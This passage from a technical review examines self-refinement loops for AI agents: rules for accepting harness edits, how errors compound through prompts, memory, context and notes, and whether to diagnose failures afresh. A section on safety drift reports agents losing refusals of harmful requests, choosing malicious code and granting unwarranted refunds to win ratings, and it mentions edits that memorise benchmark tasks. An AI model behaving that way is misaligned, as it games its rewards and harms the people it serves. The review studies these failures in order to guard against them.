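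The incumbent in the expenses example fails 8 of 20 folders, so $Z = 0.4$. The edit that opens every file fixes six folders, which makes $G = 0.30$, and breaks two of the twelve solved folders, which makes $D = 0.167$. The overall gain is at least $0.30 - 0.6 \times 0.167 = 0.20$, or four folders.

A loop can only estimate these quantities, so Cai and colleagues subtract a safety margin for error. Their main rule also sets a limit on $D$ and assumes that every candidate does the maximum damage allowed. This can block every further edit. Suppose an agent already solves 95% of its tasks and the limit is 0.10. The rule requires a gain of more than $0.95 \times 0.10 = 0.095$, but fixing every remaining failure would gain only 0.05, so the rule would reject even a perfect edit. A second version of the rule subtracts each candidate's measured damage instead, so it can accept improvements even when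 the main rule blocks every edit.

Unlike PACE, the theory gives a guarantee for the whole run. The developer divides the allowed chance of error among the rounds, for example 5% split into 0.25% for each of 20 rounds. With 95% probability, the final agent is then better than the first by at least the sum of the gains guaranteed for the accepted edits. This guarantee requires fresh reference data after each accepted edit. Smaller gains also take more evaluations to confirm. In the worst case, the minimum expected number of evaluations doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

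Cai and colleagues tested how many good edits a cautious rule might reject on DS-1000, a set of data-science coding problems. They used three methods of generating edits, which produced 288 outputs. Depending on the method, 26% to 39% of the outputs met the target for improvement on separate audit tasks. The rule, which relied on 48 validation tasks, accepted two of the 288.

Some of these roughly one hundred rejected edits may not have been good, because the audit figures are uncertain and the target allowed so much change on solved tasks that an edit could meet it while lowering the overall score. But further runs on one rejected edit supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the audit tasks. During validation, its estimated gain on failed tasks had been 14.6 points, but the lower confidence limit was 3.8, below the required 5.

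### Limiting the edits themselves

Statistical tests can't detect an edit that memorises the selection tasks, because its improvement on those tasks is real. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts which edits a loop can propose as well as which it can accept.

The number of separate changes in each proposal shrinks during a run of $T$ rounds. In round $t$, the limit, rounded to a whole number, is

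$$b_t = b_{\min} + (b_{\max}-b_{\min})\,\tfrac{1}{2}\big(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\big).$$

If the limit on changes per edit falls steadily from five to one, it is three halfway through. Early edits can combine changes that work only together, while later edits contain fewer changes, so it is easier to see which one helped.

Before testing an edit, a critic model reads it and rejects it if it contains task names, answers or other content specific to the benchmark. The edit must then score no lower than the best score so far minus a noise margin, which the loop estimates by running the unchanged harness several times. This rule stops small losses from adding up, but it is looser than PACE's because it doesn't require proof of improvement. A candidate with a clear gain also has to justify any increase in token use. Finally, a pruner lists parts of the harness that have produced no measured gain recently,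 so that the model proposing edits can delete them.

Xia and colleagues tested these limits by evolving a harness on legal tasks and then running it on three other workplace benchmarks:

| | Legal tasks used by the loop | Other legal tasks | Average on other benchmarks | Million tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| No limits | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
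| Limits on acceptance only | 90.7 | 88.8 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| Limits on proposals only | 91.5 | 88.7 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| All limits | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The harness with no limits did best on the tasks used by the loop and nearly as well as the restricted one on other legal tasks. The difference appeared on the other benchmarks, so testing only on held-out legal tasks would not have revealed it. The results have no error bars, and some of the gaps between the restricted versions are small enough to be noise.

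The largest gain from the full method was 14.1 points, with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the command-line tasks used during the loop. The same harness gained only 2.2 points on software issues not used in the loop. The largest gain on any unused benchmark was 4.7 points, with Claude Opus 4.8 on the workplace tasks in JobBench.

*HarnessEvolve* also has a model read each edit before testing it, and rejects edits that contain leaked answers or more than five new examples. Without this check, final accuracy on one set of telecom tasks was 80.1% instead of 86.9%. Edits that pass must not lower the score on the current batch of 40 tasks, and can lose no more than one task on either of the previous two batches. An edit can still break tasks from older batches, but the loop uses a separate validation set to choose which version to keep, which helps catch this.

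### How much caution is worthwhile

A strict rule prevents harm but also gives up real gains, and the better choice depends on what the loop usually proposes. Suppose good edits add 3 points and bad ones subtract 2. The table shows the expected total change after ten proposals, if the loop scores each on new tasks and the effects add up:

| | Greedy | 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 20% good edits, measurement error of 4 points | −0.3 | +0.9 |
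| 20% good edits, measurement error of 2 points | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| 50% good edits, measurement error of 4 points | +8.5 | +2.6 |

The strict test works best only when most edits are bad and the scores are noisy. With better measurements or proposals, it rejects too many good edits. This is consistent with Hu and Tang's TREC runs, where cautious acceptance led to worse results.

A loop could therefore start with a loose rule and tighten it once most proposed edits begin to do harm. If an edit could delete data or weaken a safety check, a strict rule makes sense from the start, because a later round may not be able to undo the damage. The loop can also keep a promising edit that narrowly fails the rule in the archive and test it on more tasks, as Cai and colleagues did with the edit their rule had rejected.

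## How do errors compound from one round to the next?

Even a strict acceptance rule lets some bad edits through, and they can affect every later round. A common way to estimate how errors add up is to give each step the same independent chance of failure. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time, the chance that it gets 50 steps in a row right is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

At 99% per step, the chance rises to 61%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to calculate how many steps $H$ an agent with step accuracy $p$ can complete with success rate $s$:

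$$H \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 34 steps. At 99% accuracy, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task the agent can manage. These figures are based on constant accuracy and an agent that never corrects a mistake, and neither assumption fits a self-refinement loop well.

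Agents correct many of their own mistakes. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 recordings of agents using websites and desktop software. The agents recovered from 725 of them (52%) without outside help. The recovery rate was 33% on web tasks and 46% to 66% on desktop tasks, depending on the model. The web recordings had no screenshots, which may have made recoveries harder to spot.

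A loop can also succeed without 50 flawless rounds, because the artifact only has to work at the end. Suppose each round has a 2% chance of breaking a working artifact and a 50% chance of repairing a broken one. By the equation for repeated self-correction, the chance that the artifact works settles at $0.50/(0.50+0.02)$, or 96%. With no repairs, that chance would be 36% after 50 rounds and still falling.

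The simple model underestimates the number of errors when one error makes the next more likely. If an agent's error rate jumps from 2% to 10% per step after its first mistake, the chance of a flawless 50-step run is still 36%, because the higher rate applies only to runs that already contain an error. But the average number of errors per run rises from 1 to about 2.5, which leaves more to find and repair.

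Errors can carry over through the artifact, through stored memories, through the model's context and through rewritten notes. Each route needs a different remedy.

### A harmful edit stays in the artifact

The expenses loop accepted the line "Open every file in the folder, whatever its format", which made the agent count some backup copies twice. Suppose a later round finds totals that are too high and adds "Ignore any amount that appears twice". That fixes the totals for folders with backups, but the agent also drops real repeat payments, such as a monthly subscription.

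If the loop then deletes the second line, the double-counting returns. If it corrects the first line to "Open every CSV and Excel file", the agent still drops repeat payments. The loop has to change both lines, even though the second edit looked like an improvement when the loop accepted it.

Compensating edits like this are likely when a loop diagnoses symptoms instead of their cause. In *AgentTether*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied 83 failed attempts by Qwen3.7-max at simulated banking tasks, 78 of which involved a wrong or missing tool action. They treated the first required action the agent got wrong as the root error. An average of 3.2 further violated checks followed it, and the median root error came four required steps before the end. In one task, the agent left the amount out of a cheque deposit, so the deposit failed and the agent couldn't close the account. When the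 agent diagnosed its own failure, it blamed the account information and repeated the faulty call.

The 3.2 figure doesn't prove that the first error caused all the later ones, because some of the tasks may have been hard enough for the agent to make several unrelated mistakes. *FoE* (2026) argues for a causal link within a reasoning model's own working. It describes errors as trees in which correcting a later mistake typically fails to stop new ones while the original mistake remains.

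A loop that saves earlier versions can undo a harmful edit by restoring the version from before it, then retesting the later edits one at a time, since some may only have compensated for the fault. This takes more work the longer the fault goes unnoticed, and a loop that relies on noisy scores may have accepted several harmful edits. Restoring an earlier prompt also doesn't undo what the agent did while using the faulty one, such as sending a customer the wrong refund.

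### A false lesson gets into memory

Some loops store past attempts instead of changing the instructions, and the agent retrieves those attempts when it meets a similar task. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. This helps if the stored attempt was right, but if it was wrong, the agent tends to copy the error, and the loop may store the new attempt as another example.

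They compared four ways of deciding what to store, using agents that queried health records, planned a car's path and classified network attacks. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. The table shows the percentage of tasks they got right:

| What the agent stored | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond a fixed starting set | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Every attempt | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
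| Attempts that a model judge approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Attempts that agreed with the known answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing every attempt in memory worked worse than adding none, most clearly on the first two tasks. To test whether errors in memory were the cause, Xiong and colleagues gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the agent stored every attempt, or every attempt that the model judge approved, the performance gap between the real and corrected memories widened over time. This is good evidence that errors spread through memory. But the best results came from a filter with access to the right answers, and those answers are usually unavailable in an unattended loop.

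Deleting examples can reverse some of the damage, but the result also depends on the judge. Xiong and colleagues removed examples that had often led to poor results. This raised accuracy on network attacks from 63.3% to 67.7% with the answer-based filter, but lowered it from 60.7% to 53.1% with the model judge, probably because the judge also removed useful examples.

A general rule derived from past attempts can be harder to remove. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle they call error reproduction. A false rule leads the agent to act wrongly, the software stores a record of the run, and a model later derives the same false rule from that record. Deleting the original rule doesn't break the cycle, because the records of the runs it influenced are still in memory.

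Suppose the expenses agent stores the rule "Excel files are only backups". It then skips the Excel files in ten folders, and the software stores those ten runs. Even if someone deletes the rule, a model looking for patterns in the runs will find that the agent consistently ignores Excel files, and may write the rule again.

Wang and colleagues tested newer models than Xiong and colleagues did, on household, shopping and science tasks. Their system keeps a record of each run and its outcome, writes a temporary lesson when a task seems to need one, and discards the lesson afterwards. They compared this with a version that stored the lessons for later use:

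| Success rate (%) | Lessons discarded | Lessons stored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household tasks | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 46.3 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household tasks | 96.0 | 92.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 54.0 | 47.3 |

Storing lessons hurt performance in all four comparisons, but that doesn't show that false rules were producing more false rules. The stored lessons might have been out of date, or correct but irrelevant to the next task. Wang and colleagues also traced which earlier lessons each new lesson came from. They flagged a lesson if tasks that used it succeeded less often than other tasks. In most of six settings, lessons derived from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged. Harder tasks could explain this pattern, and Wang and colleagues accept that the evidence can't establish cause.

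A separate test suggests that the immediate harm from a false rule can be small. On 30 phone-app tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without rules, 40% with correct rules and 20% with deliberately false ones. The difference between no rules and false rules is about one task. The gain from correct rules was larger, so they can be well worth keeping if the loop can identify them.

To remove a false rule completely, the loop needs a record of which rules the agent had read before each run. It can then delete the rule, delete or mark the runs made under it, and check any rules derived from those runs. Pruning rules by how often they accompany success may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a method that pruned this way beat simply storing lessons in only one of six settings, although the two methods also differed in other ways.

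A lesson that works at first can also stop working later. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026), an agent that repaired a mistake and stored the lesson got the task right on 77% of second encounters and 67% of third ones, compared with 52% and 43% for an agent that only retried. Some of those first repairs were presumably lucky, so one later success doesn't show that a lesson has solved the problem.

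### Earlier mistakes stay in the context

Mistakes still in a model's context can also influence it, even if nobody has stored them as lessons. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of 100 common words. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

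Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when answering directly, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so a wrong total didn't automatically make every later turn wrong.

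The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning and found that making models larger didn't prevent it.

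By contrast, the Qwen3 reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had stable accuracy on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have made them focus on solving the task instead of continuing the pattern of errors. Their software also removed earlier reasoning from the conversation, and the models didn't refer back to their previous answers. The experiment doesn't show which of these factors kept accuracy stable.

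Reasoning may not solve the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that mistakes in the context lowered the performance of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro by 38% on maths and 40% on coding. The tests differ, though, and a wrong answer to the current problem may be harder to ignore than an old wrong total.

Sinha and colleagues also found some evidence of self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read descriptions of failed agent runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled it. The estimate is rough because they looked for descriptions of agents repeating or building on mistakes, and agents can do this for other reasons.

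Removing the old turns reverses this effect more reliably than asking the model to check itself. When Sinha and colleagues kept only the most recent turns, one of the non-reasoning models stayed accurate for longer. Dropping old turns works for a running total, where the model needs only the latest value, but an agent repairing software may need something it learned 40 turns ago. Prompting models to recheck earlier answers helped some of them at first, but the extra text then used up the context. The reasoning models hardly benefited and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

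Deleting a failed attempt can also lead a model to repeat it. If the software deletes both the call and the error message, the context is the same as before the failure, so a model without random sampling will make the same call again. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studied small models that repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. Replacing the exact call with a description of what went wrong removed 76% of the effect. A loop should therefore clear the faulty text but keep a record that the attempt failed and why.

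### A correct diagnosis can wear off

Old behaviour can return even when the model has been told what to change. AgentTether identifies where a failed run went wrong and puts written guidance at the start of the next attempt. In 173 such reruns, 99% of agents were following the guidance immediately afterwards. The share that had broken none of its instructions was 71% by the fifth tool call and less than half by the thirteenth. On banking tasks, it fell below half by the eighth call.

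Zhao and colleagues describe this as agents drifting back from a correct diagnosis to old behaviour, such as repeating unproductive calls. Their measurement is stricter than that description suggests, because one violation counted against a run for good, even if the agent followed the guidance again on the next call. They also didn't verify that every instruction was right, so an agent may sometimes have had good reason to ignore one.

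Reminders during the run seem to help. AgentTether can check the agent's actions as it works and add a correction when they depart from the guidance. These are the results for the 83 banking tasks that Qwen3.7-max had failed, with up to three more attempts at each:

| Help given between or during attempts | Tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| The agent's own reflection | 22 |
| AgentTether's guidance at the start | 39 |
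| The same guidance, plus reminders during the run | 49 |

The version with reminders repaired 13 tasks that the version without them did not, and failed on three that the other repaired. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the reminders helped little or not at all on the easier shopping and airline tasks.

AgentTether also keeps a record of which faults it has fixed and which remain. Without this record, the share of banking tasks it repaired fell from 59% to 35%. A retry can fix one mistake while bringing back another, and the record makes this easier to notice. This result supports keeping some history, even though bad history can also cause errors.

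### Rewriting the notes loses detail

A loop that repeatedly summarises its notes can get worse even if everything it keeps is true. If each rewrite preserved 95% of the useful details, about 36% ($0.95^{20}$) would remain after 20 rewrites. The simple compounding model fits this case fairly well because a rewrite can't recover a detail from notes that no longer contain it.

The loss can also happen all at once. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that rewrote all its notes after each phone-app task. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. On the next step, the model cut them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored with no notes. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse.

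This one case shows that collapse can happen, but not how often. Missing information alone doesn't easily explain why the score fell below the original one. The few remaining notes may have misled the agent, or the score may have varied by chance.

Zhang and colleagues' method, ACE, avoids full rewrites. It stores notes as separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or misled the agent. A model proposes small additions or corrections, and ordinary software merges them into the list. A later step removes near-duplicates. On the phone-app tasks, ACE averaged 59.5%, compared with 51.9% for the older method, which rewrote its notes, and 42.4% for an agent using neither. The two methods also differ in other ways, so avoiding rewrites may not explain the whole gain.

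Separate entries protect false lessons as well as true ones. On a financial labelling task, ACE scored 76.7% when it had the right answers to learn from and 67.3% without them, below the unaided model's 70.7%. A loop can recover from a collapse by restoring an earlier copy of the notes, or by rebuilding them from the original runs if it kept those, but neither will help much if the notes were already wrong before the collapse.

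### Safety can drift too

An agent in a self-refinement loop can become less likely to refuse harmful requests as it improves at its task. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which each generation loses 1% of its safety compliance, which adds up to a loss of about 40% after 50 generations. The measured cases don't follow such a smooth curve.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested several kinds of self-improving agent, including some with fixed weights. In one test, a coding agent using Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through ordinary software issues for three rounds and summarised useful strategies. The researchers then asked it to write harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4% of requests, down from 99.4%, and the share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

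In another test, a search procedure spent 20 rounds improving the workflow of an agent that solved small programming problems. The agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The final workflow generated three answers and combined or chose between them, a seemingly safe design. In the example Shao and colleagues examined, the selection step picked a complete piece of malicious code over a harmless simulation, apparently because the code was more detailed.

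Drift can also be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and checked the agent on ten test requests every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety fell sharply. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, and it then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Ten requests are too few to measure the size of the change well, but the cause is fairly clear from the logs.

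These tests don't by themselves rule out that any long addition to the prompt would weaken refusals. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, checked this by replacing the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. The agents had gathered their experience only from harmless web tasks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the researchers gave the agents harmful browser tasks:

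| Successful attacks (%) | Before | With stored experience | With extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase. The stored experience contained examples of completing tasks but none of refusing them, and retrieving more examples made the agents less safe. In longer tests in a simulated household, attacks became more successful early on, and no model returned to its original level.

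This kind of drift is harder to catch than a false lesson because each stored example can be accurate and useful. A filter that removes failed attempts would keep them all. An acceptance rule based on task scores would also miss the problem, since the agent is getting better at its tasks.

Because the weights don't change, removing the stored text or restoring the old workflow should bring back the original behaviour. Keeping the benefits without the drift is harder. Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, which raised the refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below 99.4%. Zhao and colleagues found that storing examples of refusals made agents safer but also made them refuse more harmless requests. A loop can at least detect both problems by testing each candidate on a fixed set of harmful and harmless requests, and reject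 any candidate that gets worse on either.

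## Should each round diagnose its failures afresh?

Old mistakes can spread through a model's context and its stored notes. One remedy is to have the model diagnose failures afresh in each round, using the current evidence without reading earlier diagnoses. But a loop stores its past in several places, so clearing one can leave old mistakes in the others.

Suppose the expenses loop has wrongly decided that the agent makes mistakes in addition. It has added "Check your addition twice" to the prompt and saved a note that the agent is bad at arithmetic, and the whole discussion is still in its context. The developer can reset four things:

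| Reset | What the loop loses | Where the mistake can survive |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation | Messages, tool results and reasoning from earlier rounds | The notes and the prompt |
| Earlier diagnoses | Explanations of past failures | The edits and notes that came from them |
| Stored notes | Plans, lessons and progress files | The prompt, and the conversation if it is still open |
| The artifact | Edits made since an earlier version | The notes, which may lead the loop to make the same edit again |

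Real loops differ in which items on this list they reset. A commentary on *Meta-Harness* contrasts it with AutoResearch, Andrej Karpathy's loop for improving a program that trains a small language model. When an edit fails to improve the score, AutoResearch restores the last good version of the program. It then works from that version and a single score, while the loop in *Meta-Harness* keeps everything it has tried.

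### Ralph and the empty context

The best-known loop that resets the conversation is Ralph, a short script that starts a coding agent over and over. The programmer Geoffrey Huntley introduced it in 2025. In each round, according to AI Hero's *why the anthropic ralph plugin sucks*, the agent starts with an empty context, reads a requirements document and a progress file, works on one task and exits. Anything the next agent needs to know has to be in a file.

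The argument for this design is that models work worse as their context fills up. AI Hero says the decline starts when the context is around 40% full, a rule of thumb not based on measurement. Dev Interrupted's *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, an interview with Huntley, covers this "context rot" and "compaction", where software summarises a long conversation to make room for more. Ralph largely avoids both by keeping each conversation short.

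An empty context doesn't guarantee a fresh diagnosis, though. If one agent writes "totals are wrong because of arithmetic" in the progress file, the next agent reads that first. Farr's *The Ralph Playbook* deals with this by using two prompts. With the building prompt, the agent works from a plan file, saves its changes and updates the plan. When the plan is out of date or wrong, the user switches to a planning prompt, and the agent compares the specifications with the code and writes a new task list without building anything. This resets the notes, but somebody has to notice that the plan is wrong.

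Resets don't help if the fault is in a file that every agent reads. In HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph*, a user describes getting poor results after running the loop without checking the specifications, which turned out to be "way off base". Each new agent would have started from the same bad instructions. The history also mentions a loop that produced six code repositories overnight. These are anecdotes, and none of them compares Ralph with an agent doing the same job in one long conversation.

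### The arithmetic in favour

The case for fresh diagnosis is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a diagnosis is wrong 30% of the time. If three rounds produce three independent diagnoses, the chance that all of them are wrong is

$$0.3^3 = 0.027.$$

Now suppose the loop carries its diagnosis forward, and a wrong one survives each later round with probability 0.8. The chance of three wrong diagnoses becomes

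$$0.3 \times 0.8^2 = 0.192.$$

So carrying the diagnosis forward makes three failures in a row about seven times as likely.

This comparison assumes the loop can detect when it has found the right diagnosis. If it just acts on the latest one, fresh diagnosis looks worse. The third fresh diagnosis is still wrong 30% of the time, while the carried-forward one is wrong only 19.2% of the time, provided the loop never abandons a correct diagnosis. Fresh diagnosis therefore depends on a good acceptance rule, one that keeps the edit based on the correct diagnosis and rejects the others.

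The figure of 2.7% also assumes that the diagnoses are independent. Suppose three-quarters of failures are easy to explain, and the model gets those wrong 10% of the time. The rest are misleading, and it gets those wrong 90% of the time. The average error rate is still 30%, but the chance that three fresh diagnoses of the same failure are all wrong is

$$0.75 \times 0.1^3 + 0.25 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.183.$$

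That is almost as bad as carrying the diagnosis forward, even though no diagnosis influenced another.

### Fresh diagnoses with the same bias

In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) ran a loop that made each diagnosis afresh, but one of their two models gave nearly the same answer every time.

The loop turns rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law into formal logic. A model translates a rule into logic, translates the result back into English, and translates that English into logic again. A solver, a program that can prove two formulas equivalent, then compares the two formal versions. If it can't show that they match, a model diagnoses which of the three steps first lost the meaning, and a separate call repairs that step and redoes the later ones. The loop runs for up to three rounds, and no call includes the conversation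 from any other.

GPT-5.2 traced the failure to the first step in 83% of its diagnoses on the traffic rules and 97% on the wildlife rules. On the traffic rules, the share was 84% in the first round, 85% in the second and 79% in the third, so diagnosing afresh hardly changed the result. Nobody marked where GPT-5.2's translations had gone wrong, but the first step was probably not at fault that often, because Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in fewer than half of cases when it diagnosed GPT-5.2's translations.

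Most of the bias came from the prompt, which told the model to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. Amrollahi and colleagues removed that instruction and asked the model to consider all three steps together. In the first round, the share of blame placed on the first step fell from 84% to 9% for the traffic rules and from 96% to 16% for the wildlife rules. Most of the blame moved to the third step. They reran only the diagnoses, not the repairs, so the new prompt may have replaced one bias with another.

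Using a different model for the diagnosis did improve the repairs. In each row of this table, GPT-5.2 wrote all the translations and repairs:

| Rules whose two formal versions matched | Traffic (150 rules) | Wildlife (76 rules) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 92 | 51 |
| Redo all three steps, with no diagnosis | 127 | 65 |
| Repair the step that GPT-5.2 blames | 124 | 60 |
| Repair the step that Claude Opus 4.6 blames | 136 | 72 |

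The loop did slightly worse with GPT-5.2's own diagnoses than with no diagnosis. GPT-5.2 blamed the first of the three steps nearly every time. Repairing that step means redoing the other two, so the result is much like restarting the whole translation, with an extra call for the diagnosis. The loop with Claude's diagnoses also used far fewer calls per repair.

Diagnosis also helped when Claude did every job. On the traffic rules, 128 matched with diagnosis, compared with 100 when the loop chose at random which step to repair. On the wildlife rules, diagnosis beat random choice, but in two repeat runs it did no better on average than redoing everything.

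There are reasons for caution about the size of these gains. Amrollahi and colleagues report no repeat runs for the combination of GPT-5.2 and Claude. A match doesn't prove a translation is right, since both formal versions can contain the same error. Claude's diagnoses were also far from perfect. Without seeing them, one of the researchers read 11 of the rules that had failed under Claude and agreed with it about the faulty step in seven.

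Still, if a loop keeps reaching the same diagnosis, starting with an empty context is unlikely to change it. Rewording the prompt or switching to a different model is more likely to produce a different one.

### New sessions reading old evidence

Several diagnoses can also share an error because they rely on the same unrepresentative runs. In Cai and colleagues' theory of reliable harness edits, independence depends on how the developer collects the data. Clearing a model's context, which the theory doesn't cover, wouldn't satisfy its conditions.

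The loop must test an edit on tasks other than the ones whose failures prompted it. In one version of the sampling procedure, the loop also leaves gaps between the tasks it records, because tasks that arrive close together may be related. For example, ten expense folders from the same client might share an odd layout that would mislead ten separate sessions in the same way.

The theory also requires new reference records after every accepted edit, because the old ones describe the previous agent and the loop has already used them to choose the new one. Once the expenses agent opens every file, a new session that reads the old traces will still diagnose it as skipping workbooks, even if the session starts with an empty context.

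### What a loop loses without a history

Forgetting everything can also lead a loop to retest edits it has already rejected. After each rejection, the loop goes back to the incumbent, so the next session starts with the same prompt and much the same failures, and may well reach the same diagnosis and propose the same edit. If 30% of fresh diagnoses lead to "Check your addition twice", a loop stuck on one incumbent for ten rounds will test that useless line about three times.

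AgentTether's results suggest that a record helps to prevent this kind of waste, since it repaired far fewer banking tasks without one.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolve Where It Matters*, go further and keep one diagnosis session open through all revisions of a task's skill file. Their system, SkillPlumber, makes the session test its diagnosis, which reduces the risk of carrying a wrong one forward.

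After each failed run, a separate session of the same model reads the trace and labels every instruction in the skill file as followed, not followed or not covered (the situation it addresses never arose). This session doesn't see the verifier's feedback. The labels help separate two causes of failure that need different edits, since an instruction the agent followed may be wrong, while one it ignored may be right but unclear.

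In the paper's example, a skill file tells the agent to settle a total in US dollars. The agent sees that every order is in euros, decides not to convert them, and fails. A model that knew only about the failure might rewrite the calculation. The label shows that the agent skipped the dollar instruction, so the diagnosis session rewords that instruction to require conversion even when all the orders use one currency.

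With each revision, the session records a hypothesis about why the run failed and a prediction of what the edit will change. A new agent then attempts the task with only the task description and the revised skill file. If that attempt also fails, the session compares its prediction with the new trace before diagnosing anything else, and it can withdraw the edit.

Tan and colleagues tested the labels on 52 tasks that GPT-5.5 had failed with its original skill file. With up to five revisions per task, the full system solved 24, while a version without labels solved 19. Both versions had solved 13 after the first revision, so the difference appeared only once the session had its own earlier edits to check. When they ran the final skill files three more times, the full system solved an average of 22.0 tasks and the version without labels 17.0. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.3 to 9.7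 tasks, so the benefit is probably real but could be small.

The persistent session rewrote 46% of the lines it had added in the previous round, compared with 4% of the other lines in the file. Persistence therefore did not prevent it from revising its earlier edits, though it may sometimes have reworded a line while keeping the diagnosis behind it.

The experiment doesn't show whether keeping the session open helped, because the version without labels kept it open too. SkillPlumber also has a library of strategies from earlier tasks, which seems to have added little, since removing it only reduced the number of solved tasks from 24 to 23.

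### Traces, scores or summaries

A loop can keep its history in files instead of a conversation. In *Meta-Harness*, the software saves the code, scores and traces of every candidate in folders, and a coding agent searches them with ordinary file commands. In the most demanding setting, the agent read a median of 82 files per round and referred to more than 20 earlier candidates. One evaluation could produce up to 10 million tokens of logs, so the agent had to choose what to read.

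The paper compares three amounts of information on a set of text-classification tasks, such as predicting a disease from a description of symptoms:

| What the agent could read about earlier candidates | Median accuracy (%) | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Scores and model-written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Everything, including full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Full traces helped a lot, but this isn't clear evidence that the agent needs a long memory. Without traces, the agent couldn't examine even the most recent failures, and much of the gain may have come from seeing those. Finding out whether older rounds matter would also require testing an agent that could read only the latest traces.

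The result for summaries is more relevant to fresh diagnosis because a summary, like an earlier diagnosis, is one model's interpretation of what happened. Adding summaries to the scores made almost no difference to the median. Better summaries might have helped more, and this is only one kind of task, but the comparison supports saving the raw runs so that the model can work out afresh in each new session why they failed.

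### Requiring new evidence

A loop can also keep a diagnosis until a test contradicts it. *Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents must collect new information in every round.

Specula looks for bugs in complex software, such as databases that run on many machines. Coding agents write a formal model of how the program behaves and a list of rules that should always hold. A checker searches the model for states that break a rule. When it finds one, an agent has to decide whether the model describes the program wrongly, the program has a bug, or the rule is mistaken.

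The later tests are good at exposing a wrong diagnosis. If the agent mistakes a real bug for a modelling error, it changes the model to rule out the bad state, and the model no longer matches recordings of the real program. If it mistakes a modelling error for a bug, it can't reproduce the bug in the real program. In both cases, the failed test gives the next round new evidence.

Cheng and colleagues used Specula on 48 systems, and the agents had to repair their model in every case. All the recorded runs converged. A single round fixed 91.3% of the errors in models and rules, and no error took more than four. The one that took four was in a rule that two network gateways are never both on standby. Each round turned up a different legitimate exception until the agent got the rule right. A fresh session without the earlier exceptions could easily have written a rule that one of them contradicted.

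These results don't show how much the demand for new evidence contributed, because Cheng and colleagues never tested Specula with only that demand removed. On five of the systems, Specula found 62 bugs while two simpler agents found two and three, but the simpler agents also lacked many of Specula's other features. And nine in ten errors were gone after one round, so few wrong diagnoses could persist.

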